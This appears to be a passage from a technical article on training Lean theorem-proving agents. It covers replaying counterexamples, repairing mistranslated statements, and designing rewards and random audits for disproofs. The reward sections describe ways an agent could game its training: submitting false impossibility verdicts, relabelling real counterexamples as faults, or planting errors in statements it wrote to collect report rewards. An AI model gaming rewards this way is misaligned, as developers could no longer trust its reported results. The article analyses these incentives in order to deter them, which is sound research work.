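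| (*x* − 2)/(*x* − 1) has derivative 1/(*x*₀ − 1)² at every *x*₀ | *x*₀ = 1 | The function is undefined there | Assume *x*₀ ≠ 1 |
| The supremum of a bounded set is a limit of points in the set | The empty set | The empty set has no real supremum | Assume the set is nonempty |
| 3 is not an isolated point of the set made up of 3 and the numbers between 1 and 2 | None | There is nothing to replay | Remove "not" |

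In the first three rows, the reviewer can find the fault directly from the witness. The last claim has no variable, so its disproof is just a proof that 3 is isolated, and the reviewer has to read the statement itself to find the fault. The reviewer also has to do this when a task asks for an object and the disproof rules out every candidate.

Replaying a counterexample also fails if the reviewer uses Lean's definitions instead of the problem author's. For example, the negative number that refuted the cube-root problem in miniF2F satisfies the hypothesis under Mathlib's definition of a power but not under the school definition.

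### Excluding the witness

When the English text is too vague to tell whether the witness counts, the developer can add the weakest natural condition that excludes the witness and ask a prover to prove or refute the repaired statement.

When a true theorem is missing a hypothesis, as in Li and colleagues' training problems, any counterexample to the resulting statement must violate that hypothesis. The counterexample therefore gives a clue about what the translator left out.

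The result of the repair needs careful reading.

| Lean claim | Intended claim | Witness excluded | Repaired statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* / *x* = 1 for every real *x* | The same, for nonzero *x* (true) | 0 | Provable |
| Every prime is odd | The same (false) | 2 | Provable |
| *n*² + *n* + 41 is always prime | The same (false) | 40 | Still false, because of 41 |
| *n*² + *n* + 41 is always prime | The same, for *n* below 40 (true) | 40 | Still false, because of 41 |

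A repaired statement can be provable or still false regardless of whether the intended claim was true, so whether the disproof survives the repair is only a hint. If excluding one boundary value makes the statement provable, a reviewer should look at the original disproof early. But the value may be a real counterexample, as 2 is for the claim about primes.

Replay gives a verdict on all four rows when the intended claim is clear. The number 2 is a prime and 40 is a natural number, so each refutes a claim that was meant to cover it, but 40 does not refute a claim meant only for numbers below 40. The repair mainly gives the reviewer a precise question to ask the problem's author, such as "Did you mean to include 0?" It can also give the developer a corrected task. Wang and colleagues repaired all 31 faulty problems and then proved the theorems that had failed.

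### One disproof from submission to decision

Suppose the English task is "Show that any number divided by itself is 1". The translator writes this as *x*/*x* = 1 for every real *x*, and the agent submits a disproof using *x* = 0.

```lean
theorem task : ∀ x : ℝ, x / x = 1 := by sorry

-- the agent's disproof, with its witness visible
theorem fails_at_zero : ¬ ((0 : ℝ) / 0 = 1) := by norm_num

-- the statement after a minimal repair
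theorem repaired : ∀ x : ℝ, x ≠ 0 → x / x = 1 := by
  intro x hx
  exact div_self hx
```

The locked statement is unchanged, so the disproof passes that check. There are no new definitions to test and no hypotheses that could contradict each other. A numerical check at random points would probably have missed the fault. A second translator might have added *x* ≠ 0 and so disagreed with the first, but it could also have copied the formula the same way.

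Replay exposes the fault because 0 / 0 has no value in ordinary arithmetic, so it isn't a case in which a number divided by itself gives something other than 1. The repaired statement excludes 0, and Lean accepts a one-step proof of it. The developer should reject the impossibility verdict, record the original statement as faulty and put the repaired version back into the set of tasks, where the agent can earn a reward by proving it.

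### What to reward

The simplest rule rewards a proof and a disproof equally. This suits a prover that is only training on Lean statements. But in the earlier example with 10,000 tasks, 2% of them impossible, it would reward 291 false impossibility verdicts and 95 correct ones.

Under a stricter rule, a disproof earns a reward only after it passes review. In that example, reviewers would have to examine 386 disproofs, less than 4% of the tasks. If they caught 90% of the false verdicts and wrongly rejected 10% of the correct ones, about 29 false verdicts and 86 correct ones would earn rewards, raising the share of rewarded verdicts that are correct from 25% to 75%. The drawback is that review takes time. A disproof that scores zero while it waits is treated as a failure, so the developer should leave the whole group of answers out of training until the review is finished.

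AlphaProof never retries a statement once it has been disproved. This rule would be weaker under GRPO, which samples several answers to the same prompt, because several of them may contain the disproof before the developer can remove the task.

A developer can also add a separate outcome for "the statement is faulty". The prompts in *LLM2Cert* include a related option, letting the model return either a concrete proof or a message that it cannot complete the task and the precise obstacle. A model that reports a faulty statement could provide a witness, the condition in the English text that the witness violates, and a proof of the repaired statement. The kernel can check the disproof and the repair, but someone still has to confirm that the English text contains the condition.

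This outcome rewards the agent for the most useful response to a mistranslation. If the reward is smaller than the reward for impossibility, an agent that notices a fault gets more by not reporting it and submitting the disproof as an impossibility verdict. If it is larger, the agent gets more by presenting real counterexamples as faults. For example, it could "repair" the false claim that every prime is odd by excluding 2 and then prove the revised claim. Equal rewards remove both incentives, and a penalty for choosing the wrong label gives the agent a reason to choose correctly.

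An agent rewarded for reporting errors in statements it wrote itself can insert an error and collect the reward, perhaps more easily than it could solve the task. Developers should therefore reward such reports only when someone else wrote the statement. Even then, if the same model produces both the translations and the proofs, training could favor translations with errors that are easy to report, unless the developer scores the translations separately.

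Wang and colleagues give an example of reward rules for a model that both writes and repairs specifications. A draft earns a reward of 1 if it is accepted and at most 0.4 if it is rejected. They train on repairs as separate tasks, so a bad draft gets no credit when a later answer fixes it. Returning a rejected draft unchanged earns 0, as does hard-coding the answers to the test cases.

They also tested different sizes of partial reward on answers logged during training. Specifications that merely restated the solution earned 0.1. At 0.3, such answers would have scored above average in groups where no answer passed every check, so training would have reinforced them. A developer could test a reward for fault reports the same way, especially on hard tasks where nothing else earns much.

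### Random audits

Reviewing every disproof may be too expensive. The developer can instead accept disproofs automatically, audit a random sample and penalize the false verdicts that turn up. Let *r* be the reward for a disproof, *c* the penalty, and *d* the chance that the developer detects a given false verdict. A detected false verdict costs the agent *c* instead of earning *r*, so its expected value is

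(1 − *d*)*r* − *dc* = *r* − *d*(*r* + *c*).

This is negative when

*d* > *r* / (*r* + *c*).

With a reward of *r* = 1 and a penalty of *c* = 4, the developer has to detect more than 20% of false verdicts. If the agent keeps the reward even when it is penalized, the threshold rises to *r*/*c*, or 25%.

The detection rate is lower than the audit rate because auditors miss some faults. If they recognize a share *m* of the false verdicts they examine, the developer has to audit more than *r* / (*m*(*r* + *c*)) of the disproofs. The table uses *r* = 1 and *m* = 80%.

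| Penalty (*c*) | Detection rate needed | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 62.5% |
| 4 | 20% | 25% |
| 9 | 10% | 12.5% |

These rates make a false verdict worse than earning nothing. If the agent can earn 0.1 by admitting that a task is unsettled, a detection rate of 18% is enough when *c* = 4, because a false verdict now has to earn more than 0.1 on average to be the better choice. An average detection rate can also hide differences between kinds of error. If auditors recognize nearly all errors at *n* = 0 but few in long definitions, errors in long definitions will still increase the agent's expected reward, and training will favor them.

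### The cost of rejecting true disproofs

Auditors will also condemn some correct disproofs. If they do this to a share *f* of those they examine, and the developer audits a share *A* of all disproofs, a correct one is worth

*r* − *Af*(*r* + *c*)

on average. At the lowest audit rate that removes the profit from false verdicts, this equals *r*(1 − *f*/*m*), whatever the penalty. With *f* = 10% and *m* = 80%, a correct disproof is still worth 87.5% of its full reward. If the auditors condemn true and false disproofs equally often, it is worth nothing.

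Too much auditing can discourage the agent from submitting any disproofs. If the developer audits every disproof with *c* = 4, a correct one is worth 0.5 on average and a false one −3. If the agent can't tell which kind it has and 80% of its disproofs are correct, submitting one is worth −0.2 on average. The agent then does better by submitting none, and the developer loses the correct verdicts along with the false ones. If the developer audits only half the disproofs, submitting one is worth 0.4 on average.

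The penalty is therefore useful mainly when the agent can see the English problem, has time to replay its own witness, and can report a fault instead of submitting a disproof. Otherwise, it learns only to avoid disproofs, much as the heavily penalized models in Bottman and Oblomkov's math experiment almost stopped answering.

Raising *r* to make up for wrongful rejections makes false verdicts harder to deter. If reviewers reject 45% of correct disproofs, the rate at which Mei and Douglas's checks flagged correct DLMF statements, *r* has to rise by a factor of about 1.8 to restore the original incentive. If *c* stays at 4, the detection rate needed to deter false verdicts then rises from 20% at *r* = 1 to 31% at *r* = 1.8. A larger *r* may also push the model toward calling possible tasks impossible, as happened with the largest counterexample rewards in *Honesty Is a Race*.

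Wrongly rejecting a disproof matters more for open problems than for contest problems. Almost every disproof of a contest problem exposes a bad translation, so a developer can reject all of them and lose very little. But a single correct disproof of an open problem may be worth more than everything else the agent produces, and a strict automatic filter could discard it. If a disproof of an open problem fails a check, it should go to a mathematician, and the agent should receive no reward or penalty until the mathematician has replayed the witness.
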